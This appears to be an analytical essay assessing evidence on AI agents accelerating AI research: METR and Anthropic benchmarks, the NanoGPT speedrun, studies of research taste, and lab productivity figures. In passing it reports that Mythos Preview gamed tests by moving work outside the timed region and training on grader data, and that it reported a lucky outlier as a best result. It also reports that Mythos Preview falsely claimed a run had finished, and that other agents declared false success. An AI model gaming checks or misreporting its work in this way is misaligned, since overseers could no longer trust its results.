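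A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, and a compiler translates code into a form that a computer can run. Mythos Preview passed all the thresholds for 4 and 8 hours of work and two of the three for 40 hours, missing only the one for the compiler.

The human figures are less reliable than they look. In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes the hours for the kernel task as estimates and says that experts wrote reference solutions for most of the tasks, which is different from timing a group of experts for 40 hours. Anthropic also ran each task 30 times and usually reported the model's best score, although the training-code figures are averages. A laboratory could also run an agent 30 times and keep the best result, but it would have to pay for the compute used by the other 29 attempts.

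The scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work. With an experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6's best result on the kernel task rose from 190× to 427×, so its result with the standard setup was far below what the model could do.

Cheating can inflate scores. In some attempts at the training-code task, Mythos Preview moved the calculation outside the part of the program that the test timed. In the forecasting task, it found the grader's data and trained on them. Anthropic excluded such attempts and had people check the highest scores.

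Anthropic originally used these tasks to rule out dangerous levels of ability. A model that failed them probably couldn't speed up AI research dramatically, but a model that passed might still lack other skills that research needs. Its models now pass almost all of them, so Anthropic no longer counts the results as evidence either way.

### Fifty-two times faster

Improvement was most striking on the training-code task. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

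The code trains a small language model on an ordinary processor (a CPU), not on the specialised chips that laboratories use for their own models. The original program must also have been very slow, because a 52-fold speed-up means that it used at most about 2% of what the processor could do, if the calculation itself stayed the same. Engineers at frontier laboratories have strong reasons to tune their main training programs, which run on thousands of expensive chips, so those programs presumably have far less room for improvement. Anthropic warns in a footnote that the result depends heavily on the starting code and isn't a real-world training speed-up.

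The comparison between models is more informative because they all started from the same code. The increase from 3 to 52 in eleven months is a large change in what agents can do with a badly optimised program. The human figure covers at most a day's work, and Anthropic doesn't estimate what an expert could achieve in a week, so the results don't show that Mythos Preview is 13 times as good as a person.

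### Money spent on NanoGPT

For a tougher test, METR used code that people had already spent almost two years improving. The code came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026, in 82 successive records.

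METR summarises an agent's performance as an expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. If the horizon is $3,000, the agent achieves more than a person when each has $1,000 to spend, but less when each has $10,000.

To find out what progress costs when people do the work, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. They had spent about 142 hours on these records, which together made training 9.8% faster, so each 1% had taken about 14 hours. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind other contributions from their code and discussions. The model had underestimated the six known cases, and after correcting for this, METR got about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, 16 hours cost $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

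METR then ran six models on record number 78, for up to five days and about $10,000 each. Every agent had constant access to 32 H100s. Training times vary from run to run, so METR reran each claimed improvement at least 40 times. The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in the reruns. The two strongest models achieved small but real gains.

| Model | Confirmed gain | Horizon if 1% costs people $1,000 | Horizon at $2,500 | Horizon at $10,000 |
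|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |

METR's central estimate is that Opus 4.8's horizon corresponds to 22 hours of human work. For $10,000, people would have made the program about 4% faster. The horizon changes a lot with the assumed human cost. A higher cost would make the agents look better, and METR thinks it probably set the cost too low. One contributor had spent about 500 more hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, and some records built on other researchers' papers.

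The agents look worse when judged on the quality of their work. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He liked GPT-5.5's redesign of the code that loads training data, which the model developed by measuring where the time went. Other changes exploited the speedrun's exact target, for example by freezing part of the network just before reaching it. He described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models than the changes to network design that people often contributed.

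The agents also used a lot of compute. Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, or $7,000 to $9,000 of a $10,000 run. Each of the two human contributors had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records, and one said that the bottleneck had been ideas rather than compute. METR partly blames its own setup, which kept 32 chips available to each agent all the time. Still, if agents work like this in a laboratory where chips are scarcer than engineers, they save engineers' time but not the compute that the laboratory is short of.

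Starting from a late record also reduced the risk that models would remember later improvements from their training data. Some had done so in earlier runs that started from a 2024 record, but none showed knowledge of records after number 78. METR couldn't establish whether OpenAI or Anthropic had trained their models on the contest itself. The study tested only agents working alone, so it doesn't show how much people could achieve with an agent's help. It also predates GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

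### Why easy gains run out

If an agent can find a 1% improvement for a few thousand dollars, a laboratory might expect ten agents to find 10%. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why this doesn't follow. They compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but reaches only the lower branches. A person works more slowly and can reach the whole tree. After some human spending x_H and agent spending x_A, the share of apples left is

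remaining = λe^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples that agents can reach, and r_H and r_A are how many apples people and agents find per dollar. The first term covers the lower branches, where both can pick, and the second covers the upper branches, where only people can.

Suppose agents can find only 20% of the possible improvements to a program, but find those ten times as fast per dollar as people do. Spending the first dollar on an agent then yields twice as many improvements as spending it on a person. But once the agent has found about 56% of the improvements it can reach, or 11% of all possible improvements, the next dollar is better spent on a person. Unlimited spending on agents would still leave 80% of the improvements undiscovered. A second copy of the same agent would mostly look for improvements that the first had already found.

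In this model, a more capable AI system causes a jump in progress, and human researchers then continue at their old rate. A lasting acceleration requires a steady supply of increasingly capable systems. Cunningham and Shetty expect progress to look smooth in practice because companies release models often, AI also assists people, and human discoveries give agents new things to optimise.

The history of the speedrun fits the model fairly well. Muon, a new training method that people developed for the contest, cut the time by 21%, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it. Two contributions credited to AI systems saved about 1.2% and 0.9% by replacing slow loops with library calls and by combining two operations on the chip. However, the newer models METR tested kept finding improvements as spending rose well into the thousands of dollars, and each doubling of spending brought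 a roughly similar gain. Returns per dollar were falling, but the agents had not clearly reached a hard limit.

Less polished code can offer more easy improvements. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on his own training program for about two days, using one H100 and experiments of about five minutes each. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that worked together, which cut the time needed to match the performance of GPT-2, a model from 2019, by about 11%. The agent needed little compute because each experiment was tiny. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to find it harder to improve pre-training, where learning whether a change works at full scale is slow and expensive. Their model treats progress as a matter of finding ideas and ignores any shortage of chips to test them.

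### Faster code as extra compute

Engineering can also ease that shortage. If training code runs 20% faster, an experiment that used to take 120 hours takes 100, and the same chips can run 1.2 times as many experiments. The gain applies to every later run that uses the code. Agents that write better code can therefore substitute for additional chips, which gives a laboratory short of compute a good reason to use some of it to run them.

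Cunningham and Shetty report that Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve made an important kernel in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster, and that its improved scheduling method recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. Google estimated that the faster kernel cut Gemini's total training time by about 1%. This is another case of Amdahl's law. The figures imply that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of training time, so even reducing its running time to zero would have saved only about 5%. A 1% saving is worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but it lets a laboratory run only about 101 experiments instead of 100.

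Many such savings can add up, but only to a limit set by hardware efficiency, the share of a chip's maximum calculating speed that a program uses. A program at 50% can at most double its speed. The practical limit is lower because chips spend some time waiting for data. Training compute is growing four- to fivefold a year, so a doubling of speed, which a laboratory can get only once, equals about five or six months of that growth.

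This ceiling limits how much faster the same calculation can run. New methods such as Muon reduce the amount of calculation needed, and no comparable limit applies to them. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Agents that could invent such methods would relax the compute limit far more than agents that tune code. But testing a new method properly also takes compute, and METR notes that a laboratory may have to spend millions of dollars on training to learn whether a change to pre-training works for a frontier model.

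### Work without a clear score

Optimisation tasks suit agents unusually well because every attempt produces a score. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, in areas where progress is easy to check. The agents did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgement. Engineers in a laboratory often have to decide what to measure before they can improve it, and choosing which ideas to test is a separate skill.

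Despite Mythos Preview's scores, Anthropic concluded that the model was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. One official made this judgement based on conversations with employees and observation of their work, and Anthropic admits that it is hard to show outsiders the basis for it. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, according to that model's system card.

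However, some of the published failures are easy to understand. After one optimisation task, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated identical code to get a lucky measurement, and it recorded one outlier as a new best result. In another session, it wrongly reported that a training run had finished, because it had mistaken the target for the progress so far.

Debugging remains difficult for newer models too. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. An agent looking for a subtle bug gets less feedback than one speeding up a program, because there may be no score that improves as it gets closer to the cause. More chips do not help until someone finds the bug, because the laboratory would only be repeating a faulty experiment.

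## Tests of whether AI can choose good research ideas

Even when an agent can build and debug any experiment, someone still has to decide which experiments to run. When compute is scarce, a laboratory can't run them all and keep whatever works, and testing a poor idea uses chips that could have tested a better one.

Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for 100 experiments, and one in ten leads to an improvement, so it gets 10 improvements. If better research taste raises the success rate to one in five, it gets 20, the same number it would get with twice the compute at the old rate.

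This assumes that all experiments use the same amount of compute and all successes are equally valuable, which is often false. In the NanoGPT contest, for example, one new training method, Muon, saved far more time than the small code changes credited to AI systems. A laboratory that doubled its success rate by choosing only safe changes could therefore make less progress.

### Ideas that looked better on paper

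*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared human ideas with ideas from an AI system in a blind study with more than 100 researchers in language processing. The system ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it generated 4,000 rough ideas for each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Reviewers rated its ideas as significantly more novel than the human ones, but they could only guess whether the ideas would work.

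In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI's ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher chose some topics and received a random idea from one of them. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. Each spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper, and 58 reviewers scored the results without knowing whether the ideas came from the AI or a human.

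| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI's ideas lost their lead on all four measures. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, but with only 43 projects, the remaining difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The researchers spent an average of 94 hours on each AI idea and 113 on each human idea. This may have lowered the AI's final scores a little, although reviewers rated the code equally good in both groups.

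Human experts didn't judge the ideas well in the study either. Their scores before the experiments mostly correlated only weakly with the scores afterwards, and for the excitement of AI ideas the correlation was negative. A laboratory that had allocated chips by the first ratings would have favoured the AI's ideas and probably gained nothing.

The model dates from 2024, so newer ones may well produce better ideas. The projects also used little compute, since most tested new ways of prompting existing models. They therefore provide little evidence about ideas for pre-training, where a wrong choice wastes far more compute.

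### Predicting which idea will work

An AI system that can't invent good ideas might still be able to recognize them, which would also save compute. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions of two methods with the same goal and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs from past papers and gave it a tool for searching the older literature. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea that appeared after the model's original training data ended.

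The trained system chose correctly in 77% of the test pairs. To compare it with people, Wen and colleagues asked 25 experts to judge 45 of the more difficult pairs, with five experts voting on each. The majority vote was correct on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was correct on 29 (64.4%). Experts often favored mathematically complicated ideas that didn't work, a mistake the system made much less often.

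Chan and colleagues cite this study as evidence that AI sometimes predicts better than experts which ideas will work. But the system's lead was only seven pairs. The best experts on each topic together got 27 pairs right, two fewer than the system, although Wen and colleagues identified them from their results on the same pairs, which inflates their score. The experts also spent only about nine minutes on each pair and couldn't test the ideas. They had published anywhere from 2 to 90 papers, so their average may not reflect how well the star researchers whom laboratories pay the most would do.

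Models without special training did worse, though perhaps not as badly as Wen and colleagues suggest. The researchers asked about each pair of ideas in both orders and counted it as correct only if the model was right both times. A model that guessed independently each time would score 25%. GPT-4.1 without special training scored a little over 50%, which the researchers describe as no better than guessing. That is accurate only if the model nearly always picked the same idea in both orders.

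*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports similar accuracy from a much smaller model. Trained on results from public leaderboards for language tasks, the model picked the better idea in 77.1% of test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without that training. On 705 recent pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis, the best of the trained versions scored only 49%, and GPT-5 scored 46%.

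That drop may be partly due to harder questions, because the second test included near-ties that the first had left out. But the drop also suggests that the model had mostly learned which methods do well on language benchmarks. The version that did best in other fields often gave superficial reasons for its choices, such as one idea being more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates.

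Published results are an imperfect test because papers seldom describe ideas that failed completely. Wen and colleagues therefore also tried their system on 33 pairs from unpublished projects, each made up of a new idea and an existing method. It judged 21 of the pairs correctly, too few to rule out luck.

Even modest accuracy could save a lot of compute. Suppose the laboratory with a 1-in-10 success rate writes down two ideas for every experiment it can afford, and a model chooses between them. If p is the original success rate and q is how often the model is right when only one of the two ideas would work, then

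new success rate = p² + 2p(1 − p)q

If q is 64%, the success rate rises from 10% to 12.5%, the same gain as from 25% more compute. If q is 77%, it rises to about 15%. If the laboratory starts with four ideas per experiment and the model chooses in two rounds, 77% accuracy raises the success rate to almost 22%, a bigger gain than from doubling the compute. The laboratory would need only descriptions of 400 ideas, which agents can write with little compute. However, the calculation assumes that the model is as accurate on the laboratory's own ideas as on published ones, and that it doesn't repeat its mistakes in the second round.

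### Choosing the next step

Researchers also make many smaller choices during a project, such as whether to repeat a failed test or change the method. Anthropic tested its models on past work sessions in which a researcher had made a wrong choice. It showed a model the session up to that point and asked it what to do next. In April 2026, Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, and earlier models did worse.

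The test included only cases where the human had gone wrong, so the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview generally makes better choices than researchers. Suppose researchers make 100 decisions and get 20 wrong. A model that improves on 64% of the bad decisions would fix about 13. If it also replaced 13 of the 80 good decisions (16%) with bad ones, letting it decide everything would bring no gain. It would still be useful to researchers who could tell when they needed a second opinion.

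The suggestions are also hard to judge. Unless someone carries out both suggested steps, deciding which is better is itself a matter of taste, and the projects that Si and colleagues studied show that such judgements can differ greatly from how the work turns out.

### Whole research projects

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested judgement over several days. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional credit for chips. The original authors then reviewed its paper as they would a conference submission.

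The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty chip environments and running hundreds of experiments. The only technical problem that people had to fix was a bug in the software running the agents. This surprised the researchers' collaborators, since 9 of the 11 who answered a question about likely failures had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

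The paper with the lower score was about models that make predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when such a model becomes less accurate on new data, without access to the correct answers. It tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap". The alarm the agent recommended instead closely resembled published methods. The agent tested it mostly on data with artificial changes, and on real changes its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

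The other agent studied whether changes to a language model's weights could control separate personality traits. It chose five traits, such as formal and cheerful, without a clear reason, and its results did not hold up when it expanded the list to ten. It measured the traits mainly by counting typical words, but it had trained the model on text full of such words, so a high score might mean only that the model had picked up the vocabulary. The paper also conceded that the method was no better than an existing one in a fair comparison.

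Both agents had started with sensible ideas, which the reviewers said resembled their own early approaches. The agents then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them after the first poor results. The agent working on the alarm rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, although it had more than 100 hours left.

AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human reviewers did, and the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, perhaps partly because the AI reviews listed serious flaws alongside trivial ones. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) describes a related weakness in AI reviews, which focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty.

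More compute would probably not have saved these projects, since both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent spent the money in just over two days. It used most of it to try out different hypotheses and had little left when it started to test one properly. An agent with poor judgement can therefore waste its compute as well as leave it unused.

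Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. The reviewers may also have preferred their own answers, which had taken them months. Some of the researchers who ran the study were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they say so openly. These biases could affect the scores, but they don't explain faults such as declaring a problem unsolvable after a few failed attempts. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time and plan to repeat the work with newer models.

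Trehan and Chopra (2026) reported similar problems in January in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*. They tried four times to produce a research paper with a team of six AI agents. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation, and the fourth led to a paper accepted by Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors. They list weak taste in designing experiments among the recurring failures. Their agents also declared success when they had obviously failed, whereas those in the later study gave up on promising ideas too soon. The setups differ too much for a precise comparison, but engineering seems to have improved faster than judgement.

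Chan and colleagues mention an automated system whose paper passed peer review at a workshop. This is weak evidence that the system can choose good research ideas, because people did much of the choosing. Wen and colleagues report that its developers picked three papers by hand from 256 the system had produced, and only one of the three was accepted.

### Whether AI can learn taste from cheap experiments

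One view is that the need for human taste in choosing research ideas will remain a bottleneck. In models by Cunningham and colleagues, if AI systems lack taste, research could still be short of human labour however many agents a laboratory runs. Feedback on the most important choices is also rare, because final training runs take so long that neither people nor AI systems get many chances to learn from them.

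The opposing view is that taste is largely skill at prediction, which improves with practice. The results of Wen and of Mule support this, because training on past outcomes made models much better at choosing between ideas, at least in a familiar field. Coding agents could also make practice faster. Each outcome in the study by Si and colleagues took a researcher about 100 hours, whereas an agent like Karpathy's could produce 6,000 results on a single chip in about 17 days. However, a model would learn much less from those results than from testing 6,000 different ideas, because they would all come from changes to the same small program.

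Small experiments can also mislead. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the training budget, so a model that had learned only from small runs would have underrated the transformer. Predicting outcomes is only part of research taste. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had plenty of results and critical reviews but did not use them to rethink their projects.

A laboratory could test the two views by having its researchers and a model trained on its past experiments rank the same new ideas before anyone tries them. It would then run the top choices of both, along with some ideas chosen at random to check whether the rejected ones were any good. If models can learn research taste from small experiments, the model's accuracy should keep rising as it trains on more of them, and its top choices should also do well in larger runs and in new areas of research. If its accuracy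 levels off or holds only for small changes to known methods, human judgement will remain scarce, and faster coding will mostly produce more experiments that have to wait for chips. The test would use scarce compute, partly on ideas that everyone expects to fail.

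## What AI laboratories report about their own work

Only a laboratory could run such a test, because outsiders cannot see its past experiments. Laboratories also hold the records that would show whether coding agents speed up their research, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published some figures from these records. The figures are self-reported, and they are hard to compare because each company chose what to count and release. Toner and colleagues point out that evidence on automated AI R&D comes almost entirely from such voluntary releases. The main outside check is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which does not cover OpenAI.

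### Code and productivity at Anthropic

Before February 2025, when Anthropic released the first version of Claude Code, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that the company merged. By May 2026, it wrote more than 80%. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because its method misses some of the code Claude wrote, and the code not attributed to AI includes lines that other software generated automatically. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. At Google, AI generates half of new code, according to an Alphabet figure cited in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026).

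Output per engineer is more informative than AI's share of the code. The number of lines each Anthropic engineer merged per day was steady from 2021 to 2024, started to rise in 2025 and reached eight times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the code also comes from work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Without Claude, Anthropic would have left the errors alone, so the fixes did not save it four years of an engineer's time.

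Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, still thinks the eightfold rise implies a large gain. He calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, under every economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025 and that Claude uses no more lines than a person for the same job. If Claude used twice as many, the eightfold rise would be fourfold, even before adjusting for quality.

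Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which excludes jobs like the 800 fixes. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR's trials had shown how easily developers overestimate their gains. *My picture of the present in AI*, a blog post from shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimated that AI sped up research engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI by a factor of only about 1.6. This is an outsider's guess about slightly older tools.

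In Slack polls, staff reported a 12-fold gain by autumn, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If people exaggerate by a similar factor each time, the doubling could be real even though the 12-fold figure is too high. But the answers may have come from different people each time, or from the most enthusiastic staff.

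A survey can also make AI look weaker than it is. In early 2026, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticises the survey because the lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", which could mean 49% or zero. Anthropic also told respondents in the survey that it would use the results to help rule out a dangerous level of ability, and it followed up only with the five whose answers implied more risk.

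METR's other objection was that AI could speed up research greatly without replacing researchers. Progress might be much faster if agents wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the direction. Evidence that Opus 4.6 could not do a junior researcher's whole job therefore did not rule out a large acceleration.

### The share of research that Claude leads

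In September 2026, Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's AI R&D Claude carries out. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI with six levels, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI system at AL5 would have to find the problem itself, decide what to do, and develop, test and deploy the solution.

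Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none reached AL5.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, describes how Anthropic arrived at these figures. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, of which 378 were the most detailed. Claude then investigated how staff do each kind of task and how much AI contributes, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. Two copies of a model may make the same mistakes. If the copy assigning levels accepted a false report of success, like Mythos Preview's about its training run, it could rate a task as led by AI when a person had to fix the work.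 Anthropic could test for this by having the staff who did the work rate a random sample of the tasks.

The rise from under 1% to 26% also depends on where the scale divides AL3 from AL4. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a small improvement in Claude would have moved them all into it. The tasks Claude leads also may not be the ones that matter most for progress.

A project that Anthropic published in April 2026 suggests how much agents can do when people set up the problem well. Researchers tested whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They measured how much each method closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the stronger model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents, which designed all the experiments they ran, closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working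 time, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. A laboratory that relied on such results would still have to spend compute on large runs to find out which methods work on large models.

### Agent time and experiments at OpenAI

OpenAI measures how much its researchers use agents rather than how much of the work agents lead. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in mid-August, or about 25 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour day. Jungco (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* that this does not mean research became 3.1 times as productive. Several agents can run at once, and six hours of failed agent work add as much to the total as six hours of successful work.

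The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 each. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The average was therefore at least $940 a day, because the top tenth contributes at least $700 and the next four-tenths at least $240. At that rate, a hypothetical organisation of 2,000 people would use $470 million of inference over 250 working days, or about 1% of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026. The average could be much higher if a few people used far more than $7,000 a day.

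A 1% share of compute would barely reduce what is left for experiments, but the share might not stay that low. If it grew at the rate of OpenAI's 100-fold rise over six months, it would reach 10% in three months.

OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments. The number per active experimenter reached its highest level in August 2026, in records that start in January 2025. It rose along with the use of coding agents, but the company's compute also grew significantly over that period. If each researcher had twice as many chips and ran twice as many experiments, agents might have contributed nothing, or they might have been essential for writing the code for the extra runs.

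Agents appear to make few of the decisions about what research to do at OpenAI. The company sorted their output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, agents also gave a lot of technical help and monitored many runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of what they wrote. This fits the tests in which agents handled the engineering well and made poor research decisions. However, the amount agents write about planning may understate how much they decide, because a plan takes far fewer words than a program. An agent could choose the next experiment in one sentence and then write 2,000 lines of code for it.

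The agents also need help with longer tasks. In the six months to July, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases with an uncertain outcome. But agents seem to have taken over much of the troubleshooting. Fewer researchers now post in one of the main technical support channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments because so few came.

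OpenAI also describes an event that gives some evidence of how scarce its chips are. On 7 August, it restricted work on Astra, its newest model, because the model might be able to carry out cyberattacks. Over the next week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These numbers imply that Astra-class work had used about a quarter of the chips and that the total allocated fell by only about 2%. Researchers apparently had other experiments ready to run within days, as one would expect if chips were the scarce input. But a company that pays for chips around the clock has reason to keep them running even on experiments of little value.

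OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than the growth in these measures. It calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks disappear.

### From productivity to pace

Amdahl's law shows how people can be four times as productive while AI progress speeds up much less. If researchers spend half of a project's time working and the other half waiting for experiments, making their work four times faster speeds up the project by a factor of 1.6. Making it 12 times faster raises that factor to 1.85. A fourfold gain would double the project's pace only if the researchers' work had originally taken at least two-thirds of the time.

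Anthropic's own estimate of the pace in August 2026 was also far below its staff's estimates of their productivity. In the public version of its risk report, it wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which a reader could have taken to mean a factor of 1.2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR was able to read and in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

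In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated R&D.

Later estimates were similar. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi cites an estimate of at least 1.5 from Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and one of about 1.7 from the card for a Haiku model. All of these estimates came from Anthropic, which has some reason to play down a speed-up that could trigger stricter safety rules, but also to advertise one to investors.

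### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR then examined the company's data itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews. They reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI, including data on unreleased models. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

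METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

| Basis of METR's estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times | 1.3 to 3 |
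| Index scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| The same scores under other analysis choices | | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index scores with models from all developers | 1.4 times | |

METR offers two possible explanations for the lower result in the last row. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that members of METR's team disagreed with one another on some points.

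METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. If so, methods and data must have improved much faster than before. In the earlier example of a combined 12-fold gain a year, doubling the overall pace would mean a 144-fold gain. With training compute still growing fourfold, efficiency would have to rise 36-fold a year instead of 3-fold, more than three times its old pace. Even if the overall pace rose only by a factor of 1.4, efficiency would have to improve almost twice as fast as before. These figures assume that benchmark scores keep pace with the combined gain. The scores may exaggerate it, because laboratories can most easily train models on well-specified tasks like those in benchmarks.

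METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI's contribution would bring it to 1.8 times the earlier rate. At the ends of METR's range, AI's contribution would bring it to about 1.2 or 2.6 times that rate. The full effect of AI is probably somewhat larger, because Claude Code was already in use for part of the earlier period. Most of the help came from agents assisting people rather than working alone.

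METR saw no evidence that limits on experimental compute, training compute, data or algorithmic progress would prevent further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data. Even if METR is right, a shortage of chips could still slow research. Research can continue, and even accelerate, while researchers wait for compute and would move faster with more of it.

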